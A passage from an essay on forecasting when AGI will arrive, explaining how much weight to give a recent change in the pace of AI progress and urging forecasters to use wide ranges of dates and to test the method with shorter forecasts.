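| Months left if the old pace returns | 63 | 77 |
| Months left if the pace is halfway between old and new | 46 | 97 |
| Months left if the new pace continues | 36 | 132 |

(The halfway pace is the average of the old and new numbers of doublings per year.)

The first row of months includes the full change in level. After the fast year, the milestone is nine months closer than expected even if progress immediately returns to normal. If the measurement is reliable, there is no reason to discount those nine months, because AI won't lose the ability it has gained. The other 27 months, the difference between the first and last rows, depend entirely on whether the new pace lasts, and the economic evidence is a reason for caution about assuming it will. The same caution applies after the slow year, when only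 five months of the delay are already certain and another 55 depend on the pace.

Forecasters have to judge how far to discount the new pace, because no study has estimated the right weight for AI. Halfway is only an illustration. A pace that has lasted three years deserves more weight than one that has lasted six months, and a single jump followed by ordinary progress deserves very little. The weight also depends on why the pace changed. If the gain came from a resource that companies can't keep increasing, the old pace is the better guide. If AI is measurably speeding up AI research, discounting toward the earlier pace could be a serious mistake.

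Forecasters should not use the slopes from the economic studies as weights. The slopes for forecasts six to ten years ahead, −0.21 and −0.44, are in standard deviations and describe growth and inflation, which tend to return to an average. AGI forecasts have no comparable record of dates and outcomes for calculating a standard deviation, and an arrival date has no average to return to. It is therefore not obvious how to correct a date that has become unusually early in the way one would lower an unusually high growth forecast.

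It is better to try several weights and see how much the probabilities change. In the example, the plausible range is three to five years after a fast year and six to 11 years after a slow one. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the evidence is too limited to give a precise date, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. A forecaster who moves most of the probability into a single year after one good result treats the pace as far better known than it is.

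Forecasters can also use the same method to make many shorter forecasts, such as test scores and time horizons a year ahead, and record every revision. If progress keeps exceeding the discounted forecasts, as it did for Todd, that is a reason to give the recent pace more weight. Short forecasts will reveal whether the method is already failing at one year, though they can't test whether the discount is right for a ten-year forecast.
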